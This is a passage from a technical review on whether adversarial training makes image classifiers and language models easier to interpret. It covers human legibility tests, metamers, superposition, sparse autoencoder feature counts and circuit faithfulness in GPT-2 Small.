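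|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.3% → 16.8% | 72.0% → 7.3% |
| Ordinary, undertrained | 69.0% → 9.8% | 60.4% → 7.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 66.4% → 19.8% | 54.4% → 18.8% |

The undertrained network is a control for the lower accuracy that adversarial training causes on the original photographs. Its results suggest that lower accuracy alone doesn't make a network better at recognising shapes. The robust network still got fewer than one in five redrawn photographs right, so it is far from recognising shapes as people do.

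Maps of the pixels that affected the answer were also sparser for the robust networks and followed the objects' contours. Chalasani and colleagues likewise found that adversarial training concentrates explanations on fewer pixels.

A network that relies more on shape doesn't necessarily contain neurons for particular shapes. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found that the hidden neurons of robust networks had no strong preference for shape or texture and were "generalists that detect low-level features". Someone looking for one neuron for ears and another for tails might therefore not find them.

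### Can people predict what a unit responds to?

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of research on adversarial robustness, noted that claims that robust networks have human-like vision were mostly based on visualisations and still needed tests with human subjects. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran a large test of this kind in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units (usually single output channels of a layer) in nine models, and 76,000 responses passed their quality checks. The models included an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained version of it.

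In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it as little as possible, alongside two new photographs. The participant had to choose which photograph activated the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time. The reference images were natural photographs from the training data in one condition and synthetic images in the other. An algorithm made the synthetic images by starting from noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to increase or decrease the unit's activation.

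With synthetic images, people did significantly better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the ordinary one, and better than on every other model except GoogLeNet, a much older network. But natural photographs were far more helpful, even for the robust model, and with them people were right about 80% of the time for all the models. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of 10 percentage points would matter in practice, and they found no practically relevant difference between models.

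The results suggest that adversarial training improved the synthetic images more than it made the units easier to understand. The algorithm makes a synthetic image by following the unit's gradient. In an ordinary network, this can increase the activation by adding patterns that mean nothing to people. A robust network responds less to such patterns, so the image has to contain something more recognisable. Natural photographs don't depend on the gradient, so if the units had become much easier to understand, people should have done better with photographs too.

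However, the photograph test may miss a benefit of robustness. Suppose a unit in an ordinary network responds to dogs' ears and to a pattern too faint for people to see. A person looking at the photographs might call it an ear detector and choose correctly in most trials, because the pattern rarely determines which photograph activates the unit more. If adversarial training removed the response to the pattern, "ear detector" would become a more complete description, but the person's score would hardly change. The difference matters most when someone might deliberately add such patterns.

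The task was also as easy as possible, because the two new photographs came from the extremes of the unit's activations. When the researchers used slightly less extreme photographs for the ordinary ResNet-50 and a CLIP model, participants' performance dropped sharply with natural reference images and fell almost to chance with synthetic ones. They didn't test the robust model this way, so it's unknown whether performance on its units would have dropped less.

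The study also looked at whether units that respond to fewer images are easier to understand, since such a unit might detect one specific thing. It found no meaningful relationship, so making activations sparser may not be enough to make individual units legible.

### Images that a network treats as the same

Another way to compare networks with people is to look at what the networks ignore. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) did this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, using metamers, which are different inputs that produce nearly the same activations in a network. They started from random noise and altered it until its activations at one stage of the network matched those of a natural image. Engstrom and colleagues used a similar method, but Feather and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the results.

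A metamer is an input that produces the same response in a network as the original but may look completely different to a person. It is the converse of an adversarial example, which looks the same to a person but changes the network's response. A network could resist every imperceptible attack and still classify some patterns of noise as dogs, so it wasn't obvious that adversarial training would help with metamers.

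Participants saw each image briefly and then chose one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. For ordinary networks, people could recognise metamers from early stages, but their accuracy was close to chance for those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. The networks still classified these images correctly.

Adversarial training made the metamers significantly easier to recognise in every image network the researchers tried. Training on random alterations of the same size did not have this effect. Making an ordinary network's metamers smoother helped less than adversarial training did. People still could not fully recognise the metamers from the late stages of the robust networks.

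More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. In another comparison, two modified versions of the same network were equally robust, but people recognised the metamers of one much more easily. Adversarial training therefore seems to make metamers more recognisable through some effect other than robustness. Other networks also recognised the metamers of robust networks more easily, and Feather and colleagues suggest that adversarial training removes some of the quirks specific to a single network.

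A preference for shape doesn't seem to be the reason either. Training networks on images with artificial textures makes them rely more on shape, but these networks' metamers were no easier to recognise than those of ordinary networks.

These results are better evidence for legibility than clear gradients, because they involve people and concern whole layers of the network. If people can recognise what a network treats as equivalent to a dog, their own idea of a dog is a better guide to how it will classify new images. But the test only shows whether a person can name the category, not which features led the network to its answer.

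### Newer tests with people

Methods for testing people have improved since Zimmermann and colleagues' study. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found that participants in the earlier task could often choose correctly by working out what a unit did not respond to. The researchers replaced the images that strongly activated each unit with ones that activated it only moderately, which should have left people guessing. People were still right 60.0% of the time for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

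The ResNet's original score was higher than the transformer's (83% against 80%), but it was only 23 points above its own baseline, while the transformer was about 26 points above its own. Colin and colleagues didn't run this control on the robust ResNet-50, so its baseline is unknown. A difference of a few points between the robust and ordinary versions could therefore reflect the task rather than the units.

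The new study used features found with sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons, to reduce the effect of superposition. Participants saw a synthetic image of each feature, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps showing where in those photographs it was active. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. Others described the feature in their own words, and the researchers measured how well the descriptions matched the images and each other.

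The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people. None of the six models was chosen for its robustness. Two were trained to classify labelled images, and the other four were foundation models, which learn from very large collections of images, in some cases with captions. The table gives the location score (50 is chance and 100 is perfect), the average similarity between different people's descriptions, and their average confidence out of 5.

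| Model | Location | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest scores for location and agreement. A picture can give someone a strong impression of what a feature means and still be misleading. This is a good reason to be cautious about the pictures from robust networks, which researchers mostly judged by whether they looked meaningful.

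The best predictor of the scores was locality, which is how much a feature's activation was concentrated in a small part of the image. Locality had a correlation of 0.91 with the location score, though this is a rough estimate because there were only six models. Models also tended to score higher when they grouped objects into broad categories as people do, but not when their judgements of fine visual similarity were closer to people's.

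Adversarial training might make features more local, since Zhang and Zhu's maps for robust networks were sparser and followed contours. But those maps show which pixels affected the final answer, not where each feature was active. A direct test would apply the new method to a robust network and an ordinary one with the same architecture. This might reveal a difference that the earlier study missed because it tested single units.

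### Sound, text, tables and control signals

Sound is the best-tested case outside vision. Feather and colleagues trained networks to recognise spoken words and asked people to identify the word in each metamer. Adversarial training on the sound wave made the metamers easier to recognise in four out of five comparisons. The improvement was larger when the attack instead altered a cochleagram, which represents sound roughly as the inner ear does.

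This partly conflicts with Cresswell's warning that robust features in audio need not match what people perceive, and it suggests that the result depends on the choice of alterations. Engstrom and colleagues describe adversarial training as a way to build human assumptions into a network, so the designer needs to know which changes people ignore. That is easier to judge for changes to pixels than for changes to the numbers that represent a word.

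Adversarial training might make a model trained on a table of medical data use fewer columns if the attack can alter each one separately. Since the columns already have names, a person would then have a shorter list of named inputs to read. But a mathematically convenient limit on the size of the attack's changes may not make medical sense, because the same numerical change could be trivial for a patient's weight and dangerous for the level of potassium in their blood.

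Control signals, such as a robot's joint angles and speeds, are even less like photographs, and a gradient over them can't form a recognisable picture. Srinivas and colleagues also point out that when every part of the input carries information about the answer, the gradient of even the best possible classifier highlights everything. This may apply to a walking robot, which may need all its joint measurements to stay upright.

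The evidence from images applies more directly to agents that see through a camera. If the mouse in the maze had to recognise cheese despite small changes to the pixels, synthetic images of its cheese detector would probably become clearer. The classifier studies give less reason to expect photographs to become more useful for understanding the detector.

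## Does adversarial training reduce the number of features a network stores?

Recognisable pictures of single features are of limited use if a network stores thousands of features and several share each neuron. Some researchers expect adversarial training to leave a network with fewer features and less overlap between them. This happens in small artificial networks, but in some image classifiers adversarial training increased the number of features.

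### More features than dimensions

A layer with two neurons outputs two numbers, so its activations are points on a plane. If each feature is a direction on that plane, at most two features can be at right angles to each other. The layer can still store five features if their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, which is an example of superposition.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found the pentagon in a small network that had to squeeze five features into two numbers and then recover them:

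$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

The input $x$ lists the strength of each feature, and $h$ holds the layer's activations. Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, $b$ is a list of constants, and $x'$ is the network's reconstruction of $x$.

The cost of superposition is interference. To read feature $j$, the network measures how far $h$ extends in that feature's direction $v_j$. If all directions have length 1, this gives

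$$v_j \cdot h = x_j + \sum_{i \neq j} x_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i),$$

where the sum is the interference from the other features. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have an overlap $v_j \cdot v_i$ of 0.31, while directions that aren't neighbours have an overlap of −0.81. If only the first feature is present, with a strength of 1, the readings are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. ReLU turns the negative readings into zero. A constant of −0.31 removes the remaining errors, though it also lowers the correct reading to 0.69.

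Superposition stops working when many features are present at once, because their interference adds up, so it is worthwhile only for sparse features, which are absent from most inputs. When the five features were dense, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five. Larger layers have room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

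Superposition makes individual neurons hard to read. If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several features. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. For example, a layer with two neurons and two perpendicular features has no superposition, but each neuron responds to both features if they lie along the diagonals between the neuron axes.

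### Why overlap helps an attacker

An attacker who wants to change the reading of one feature has to change that feature itself, unless other features overlap with it. Changing any overlapping feature also shifts the reading slightly.

Suppose a layer stores 100 features in 20 dimensions, with their directions spread as evenly as possible. Two features then typically overlap by about 0.2, positive or negative. An attacker who can make a change of total length 0.1 could move the target feature's reading by 0.1 by changing only that feature, or by 0.22 by spreading the change over all 100 features in proportion to their overlaps with the target. If the limit is instead 0.1 for each feature, the attacker can change all of them at once and move the reading by as much as 2.1.

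Elhage and colleagues measured this effect in their toy networks, using attacks 10% as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They pointed out that if superposition causes vulnerability, making a network robust means removing the superposition. The network would then store fewer features and perform worse, but might be easier to interpret.

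"Toy Models of Superposition" leaves open how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in real networks, since other theories also explain them. It also reports a brief experiment with adversarial training on a toy network. The training reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks with a norm 80% as large as the input's.

### Adversarial training in toy networks

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the prediction more thoroughly on networks that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions. They first trained 30 ordinary networks on data in which each feature appeared in 10% to 100% of the inputs. As features became rarer, the networks used more superposition and generally became more vulnerable. The researchers then trained new networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs.

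The researchers counted features per dimension by adding up the squares of all the weights in $W$ and dividing by the size of the layer. A stored feature has a direction of length about 1, so it adds about 1 to the total, while an ignored feature adds nothing. The adversarially trained networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks trained on equally sparse data. The researchers also examined one network of each type in detail, and the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary one.

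The remaining features kept a very similar arrangement. A network's vulnerability depended on more than its amount of superposition. Networks were less vulnerable when their features formed opposite pairs, and the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some patterns of overlap are easier to attack than others.

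### Which features disappear

Elimadi used the same kind of toy network in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* to find out which features adversarial training removes. In the main experiment, 30 features were strong, with values up to 6.0, and 70 weak features, with values up to 0.2, stood for non-robust ones. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity. At the two highest levels, the ordinary network dropped none.

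The experiment's design almost guarantees the perfect match. The attack is 10% as long as the average input, and the strong features make the inputs long. Based on the data-generation code printed in the paper, the attack's length is about 0.9 or more, over four times the largest value a weak feature can have. When each feature is present 10% of the time, a typical input contains about seven weak features with a combined length of about 0.5, so the attacker can erase all of them at once.

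Dropping the weak features also adds very little to the network's loss. The loss is a squared error, and the strong features are 30 times larger, so ignoring a strong feature adds about 900 times as much to the loss as ignoring a weak one. The experiment therefore confirms a rule that already held for linear classifiers, which drop features that are small compared with the attack. It is weaker evidence about photographs, where a feature's strength may not determine how easily an attacker can change it. Elimadi describes the setup as an approximation and notes that the results can depend on the ratio between the two strengths.

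An earlier experiment in the same paper avoids this problem by making all 100 features equally strong. The adversarially trained networks again dropped more features than ordinary ones. But Elimadi chose the four sparsity levels because the difference was consistent there. Both kinds of network dropped most features when features were absent less than about 70% of the time, and kept them all when features were absent at least 98% of the time.

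The paper also reports that the dropped features interfered more with the others than the kept ones did, but this result is doubtful. $W$ has a row for each of the 20 hidden units and a column for each of the 100 features. The printed formula for interference uses $WW^\top$, a 20-by-20 table that compares hidden units. Comparing features would require the 100-by-100 table $W^\top W$. This may only be a misprint, but the paper also scales $W$ before measuring interference. If this gives every column the same length, the result for dropped features is mostly noise, because their columns were originally shorter than 0.01. The count of dropped features doesn't depend on this formula.

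After adversarial training, the network still stored 30 features in 20 dimensions. It had less superposition than before, but some of its hidden units still responded to more than one feature.

### Sparse autoencoders and a real classifier

In a toy network, researchers know the features because they created them. In a real network they have to find them first, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which turns a layer's activations $x$ into a longer list of numbers $z$ and then tries to rebuild the activations from it:

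$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad x' = \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction in the SAE's dictionary, and $z_i$ is how strongly that entry is active. Training minimises

$$\|x - x'\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most entries to zero. The TopK version instead keeps only the $k$ largest entries. If the network builds its activations by adding up a few features at a time, the active entries should correspond to those features.

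Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on ResNet-18 classifiers of ImageNet photographs. One classifier was trained normally, and three were trained adversarially against attacks of increasing strength. With 8, 16 or 32 active entries per input, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust classifiers more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because activations are harder for an SAE to reconstruct when more features are active and they overlap more.

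Gorton and Lewis could think of no other reason for the improvement, but adversarial training might also make a layer's activations vary in fewer directions, as sharpness-aware minimisation often does. A few dictionary entries could then reconstruct the activations better even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before. Gorton and Lewis standardised each classifier's activations, which removes differences in scale but wouldn't rule out this explanation.

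They also measured how attacks change the number of active entries. In the last stage of a ResNet-18, ordinary photographs activated 126 entries on average. A single-step attack raised this only to 128, while a stronger, multi-step attack raised it to 351. The larger increase fits the idea that attacks push many overlapping features at once, but an SAE trained on ordinary photographs may need extra entries to describe any unfamiliar pattern of activations.

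### Counting effective features

Reconstruction error is an indirect measure of how many features a network has. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, developed a count that uses an SAE but doesn't treat all its entries equally. They add up how strongly each entry is active over many inputs and divide by the total for all entries. This gives each entry a share $p_i$. The number of effective features is then

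$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the shares. If four entries have equal shares, $F$ is 4. If their shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.21 and $F$ is about 3.36, because the network relies more on some of them than on others. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons $N$ gives the amount of superposition, $\psi = F/N$. A layer with $\psi = 2$ has twice as many effective features as neurons.

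On toy networks, the feature count from SAEs correlated at 0.94 with a count the researchers calculated directly from the weights. However, the SAE count depends on the SAE's settings. When the penalty on active entries was too weak, larger dictionaries kept finding more features, probably by splitting real ones into finer pieces. An entry for dogs might become separate entries for poodles and terriers, even though the network hadn't changed. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using the count to compare networks under identical settings, not as a literal number of features.

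$F$ can also rise when the network gains no features. If one of ten features has a share of 73% and the other nine have 3% each, $F$ is about 3.2. If training evens out the shares, $F$ rises to 10, although a person would still have the same ten features to read.

### When adversarial training adds features

Bereska and colleagues trained networks of various sizes on images of handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects. They varied the strength of the adversarial training and, for the digits and clothing, the number of classes the network had to distinguish. They compared the number of effective features in these networks with the number in an ordinary network.

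| Network and task | Effect of adversarial training on effective features |
|---|---|
| Digits or clothing, two classes | Up to twice as many |
| Digits or clothing, three classes | More with weak attacks, fewer with strong ones |
| Digits or clothing, ten classes | Up to 60% fewer |
| ResNet-18 on everyday objects, early layers | Up to 50% fewer |
| ResNet-18 on everyday objects, deep layers | Up to four times as many |

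The effect also depended on the network's size. Networks with a single layer of eight units lost features regardless of the number of classes, while those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes. Cutting the ResNet-18 to a quarter of its width stopped its deep layers from gaining features, but its early layers still lost them.

The researchers describe two regimes. In the abundance regime, the task is easy for a network of that size, so the network has room to add features that help it withstand attacks. In the scarcity regime, the task already takes up most of the network's capacity, so it has to drop some features to make the others more robust.

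Abundance resembles a simpler case, Shah and colleagues' slab data, in which a network needed only one feature to classify the inputs but had to combine several to resist an attack. Scarcity resembles the toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, which were short of space from the start. The law of robustness also fits scarcity, since it implies that a network often needs extra capacity to fit its data robustly.

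Dropout is also robustness training in a broad sense, because it trains the network to work while random neurons are switched off. In small networks trained on an artificial logic task, dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to half and lowered accuracy. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the networks copied each feature across several neurons, which left less room for other features. A person might then have fewer features to read but find several mixed together in each neuron.

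### Do the two regimes reconcile the studies?

Gorton and Lewis found signs of less superposition in a ResNet-18, while Bereska and colleagues found up to four times as many effective features in the deep layers of the same architecture. The results may differ because Gorton and Lewis used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and Bereska and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which has ten. The same network could lack capacity for the first task and have plenty for the second.

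The studies also measured different things, so they may not conflict. A layer could gain features and still become easier to reconstruct if fewer of them were active on each image. Applying both measures to the same pair of networks would settle this.

Nobody has an independent measure of how much capacity a task needs. Researchers can rank tasks by number of classes and networks by width, but they can't calculate beforehand where one regime ends and the other begins. With three classes, weak attacks added features and strong ones removed them, although the images and the network were the same. If we explained this by saying that stronger attacks make the task harder, almost any result would fit one of the regimes. Bereska and colleagues list the three-class pattern as unexplained. They also found, contrary to their expectations, that some networks had fewer features with two classes than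 with three.

Even so, their results are strong evidence against the idea that adversarial training always reduces the number of features. They also make it less likely that robust classifiers produce clearer pictures simply because they have fewer features. Bereska and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may instead replace obscure shortcuts with richer features that people find more natural. This fits the metamer tests, in which people recognised more of what robust networks responded to.

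In the ResNet-18, adversarial training reduced the number of features in the early layers and increased it in the deep layers. The increase probably matters more to someone who wants to know what a network recognises, because early layers usually detect edges and simple patterns, while deep layers represent whole objects and their parts.

Many agents in research are closer to having spare capacity than to running short of it. The mouse in the maze has a simple task and only a few possible moves, so a large network would have more capacity than it needs. If the same pattern held for agents, adversarial training could give the mouse's network more features, such as several partly redundant ways to detect cheese.

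### Robustness from rearranging features

A network may not need to drop a feature to become robust. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied how attacks depend on the arrangement of features in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Their toy network received several pieces of evidence for each class, had to compress them all into a small number of dimensions, and then had to pick the class with the largest total.

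When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it gave each class a direction perpendicular to all the others. The researchers tried to fool it 1,000 times and failed every time. An attacker could change the network's answer only by making another class's total the largest, which made the new answer correct.

With fewer dimensions than classes, the directions overlapped and attacks succeeded. The researchers proved that the best attack of limited length is

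$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s),$$

where $W_e$ compresses the input, $w_s$ is the direction of the original class and $w_t$ is the direction of the class the attacker wants. The formula changes each piece of evidence in proportion to how much its direction overlaps with the difference between these two classes. Attacks found by a standard search closely matched the formula, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score about 0.

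The researchers then trained vision transformers to sort photographs into ten classes, with a narrow layer inserted before the output. An attack that makes a network mistake a truck for a car also changes the scores of other classes, such as horse and ship. When the narrow layer had two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted these side effects well, with a correlation of 0.89. When it had ten, the correlation was only 0.16, but some attacks still succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't the only cause.

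Weight decay can also force features together. When the researchers removed the narrow layer and increased weight decay, the activations went from varying mainly in 29 directions to mainly six, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The network still had to distinguish ten classes, so their directions had to overlap more. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which also tends to lower the rank of a layer, might have a similar effect.

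Ilyas and colleagues treat robustness as a property of the feature itself, whereas Stevinson and colleagues say the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on its direction. Suppose a classifier distinguishes cats from dogs and also stores the colour of the sofa. An attacker can use the sofa's colour to change the answer if its direction overlaps with the difference between cat and dog, but not if the two are perpendicular.

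Adversarial training could therefore rotate the sofa feature's direction without removing the feature. The number of features would stay the same, but each would be easier to separate from the others. Such rotations might explain why some of Gorton and Lewis's networks were more robust than expected from their level of superposition, although the general arrangement of features in those networks hardly changed. Stevinson and colleagues leave how adversarial training affects the arrangement to future work.

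### Are ordinary neurons already readable?

Adversarial training can improve legibility only where ordinary networks are hard to read, and recent work suggests that language models are easier to read than researchers had thought. Polysemantic neurons were a major reason researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. In 2023, researchers scored the neurons of a small language model for interpretability, and the median neuron got 0 out of 14.

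In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most of this difficulty came from poor tools and older architectures, not from superposition. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. In the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job rather than two.

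The essay also revisits InceptionV1, an image classifier that provided some of the first evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After Cammarata updated the architecture, keeping the network's size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as a single neuron for all kinds of car, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated concepts. If this holds generally, a network short of capacity may have coarser features instead of overlapping ones, and adversarial training would have less overlap to remove.

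In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested similar claims on a newer Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model selected for each input raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Most neurons had one dominant role, although some were polysemantic. Lewis, a co-author of the paper, had previously argued alongside Gorton that superposition explains adversarial examples.

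Research at Anthropic supports the same conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model activates for two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

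These studies use different standards for whether a neuron has a single meaning. A neuron that contributes one concept at a time could still contribute different concepts in different contexts, and a neuron with one main function may have a few minor ones. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that the same unit can pass one test for having a single meaning and fail another. The results, including Arora and colleagues' comparison of neurons with SAE entries, still agree on the general direction.

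Readable neurons don't rule out superposition elsewhere in a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects to find it in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. The residual stream must carry information from many layers in a limited number of dimensions, so it needs more compression. Attackers could exploit overlapping features there even if every neuron had a single clear meaning.

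Even if a model's neurons are readable, there may be too many of them to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

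If most neurons in ordinary language models already have clear meanings, adversarial training has less room to improve them, though it might still help with weak activations. Tigges and colleagues found that descriptions of a neuron were most precise when it responded strongly, which is also when the model depended on it most. Weak activations matter little on ordinary text. But an attack could make them matter by pushing thousands of neurons slightly in the same harmful direction, and someone relying on the descriptions might not notice.

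## Do fewer features make a computation easier to trace?

A complete list of a network's features would not show how the network combines them. Researchers work that out by looking for circuits, and we might expect a network with fewer features to have smaller circuits. Elimadi tested this directly by comparing two versions of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters.

### A circuit for choosing a name

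In Elimadi's main task, indirect object identification, the model has to choose "Mary" over the repeated name "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) had already explained much of how GPT-2 Small does this. The model finds the names, rules out the one that appears twice, and outputs the other.

Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, carry out these steps. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Inhibition heads use this signal to turn the name-mover heads' attention away from "John", and the name movers then copy "Mary" to the output. The whole circuit has 26 heads. Wang and colleagues measured performance as the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, and the circuit alone kept 87% of that difference.

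The circuit also helped the researchers predict a weakness. If the model rules out whichever name appears twice, a second mention of Mary should cause errors. When they added a sentence that mentioned her again, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from less than 1%.

Redundancy made the circuit harder to find. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name movers, the score difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. The researchers suspect that training with dropout caused this redundancy. If so, one kind of robustness training added parts to the model that a person has to trace.

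### Ranking the connections

GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections, or edges, among its 144 attention heads, 12 layers of neurons, input and output. The most direct way to test an edge is activation patching. Researchers run the model on a normal prompt but give that edge the value it would have on a corrupted prompt, such as one with the names swapped. If the score changes a lot, the edge matters. This takes a separate run for every edge.

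Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates all these effects at once. For an edge with value $e$ and a performance measure $L$, the estimate is

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corrupt}} - e_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla_e L,$$

where $\nabla_e L$ is the gradient of $L$ with respect to the edge's value. The circuit consists of the $k$ edges with the largest estimates, whether positive or negative.

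The estimate can miss an important edge if $L$ is flat near the normal value. Suppose $L = \max(0, e-1)$ and corruption moves $e$ from 0 to 3. The true change in $L$ is 2, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) instead averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts. With five blends, the estimate in this example is 1.8. Elimadi used this version.

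Faithfulness is then

$$F(k) = \frac{Y_k - Y_{\text{corrupt}}}{Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{corrupt}}},$$

where $Y_k$ is the score when only the top $k$ edges have their normal values. If the full model scores 3.5 on normal prompts and −3.5 on corrupted ones, a circuit that scores 2.8 has a faithfulness of 0.9.

Hanna and colleagues aimed for at least 85% faithfulness with 1–2% of the edges, or roughly 325 to 650 edges in GPT-2 Small. On the name task, circuits built from their estimated rankings levelled off at about 60% faithfulness, while those built from activation patching rankings quickly exceeded 80%. A circuit can therefore look large because the method ranked the edges badly.

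### Two versions of the same model

Elimadi first tried to train models from scratch, but the ordinary one got only 55.4% of the name prompts right. Elimadi therefore started both the ordinary and the robust model from the published GPT-2 Small weights and trained them on the same billion tokens of web text in the same order. For the robust model, half of the loss came from text altered by an attack, which could change each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, by up to 10% of the average embedding's length.

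After training, this attack raised the loss by 0.36 in the robust model and 1.64 in the ordinary one. Both models remained almost perfect at the name task, with 99.4% and 99.6% accuracy.

Elimadi then trained an SAE with 12,288 entries on each model's activations, two thirds of the way through the network. Reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the robust model. At the words that matter for the task, 1,196 entries became active in the robust model, 26% fewer than the 1,612 in the ordinary one. Elimadi also estimated how much each entry affected the answer. The most important 276 entries accounted for 90% of the total effect in the robust model, compared with 343 in the ordinary one. Repeating the SAE training twice with different random seeds gave the same ordering each time.

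The robust model was also simpler by a measure that doesn't use an SAE, with more of the variation in its activations lying along a few directions. Elimadi takes this to confirm that the SAE results are not an artefact. But it also fits the less interesting explanation for Gorton and Lewis's similar result, that activations are easier to reconstruct when they vary in fewer directions.

The circuits did not shrink in the same way. The table gives the smallest circuit that reached each level of faithfulness.

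| Required faithfulness | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 edges | 1,000 edges |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Elimadi tested only 16 circuit sizes, each about twice the one before, so circuits recorded as the same size could differ by a factor of nearly two. At 95%, the ordinary model needed about half of its edges.

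### How large is the gap?

The faithfulness at each circuit size gives a less dramatic picture:

| Edges kept | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

With 1,000 edges, the two models' faithfulness differs by only four points. The fourfold gap in the number of edges needed to reach 90% faithfulness arises because the ordinary model's faithfulness hardly rises between 1,000 and 8,000 edges. If that model's faithfulness had been one point higher at 2,000 edges, the gap would have been twofold.

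The robust model's faithfulness also falls from 0.97 to 0.92 between 2,000 and 4,000 edges, probably because some of the added edges work against the right answer. If we require faithfulness to stay above 0.95 as the circuit grows, the robust model needs 8,000 edges, and the gap shrinks from eightfold to twofold. The robust model's circuits are still more faithful at every size from 1,000 to 16,000 edges, but the ordinary model's circuit is more faithful at 512 edges, which is within the range Hanna and colleagues aimed for.

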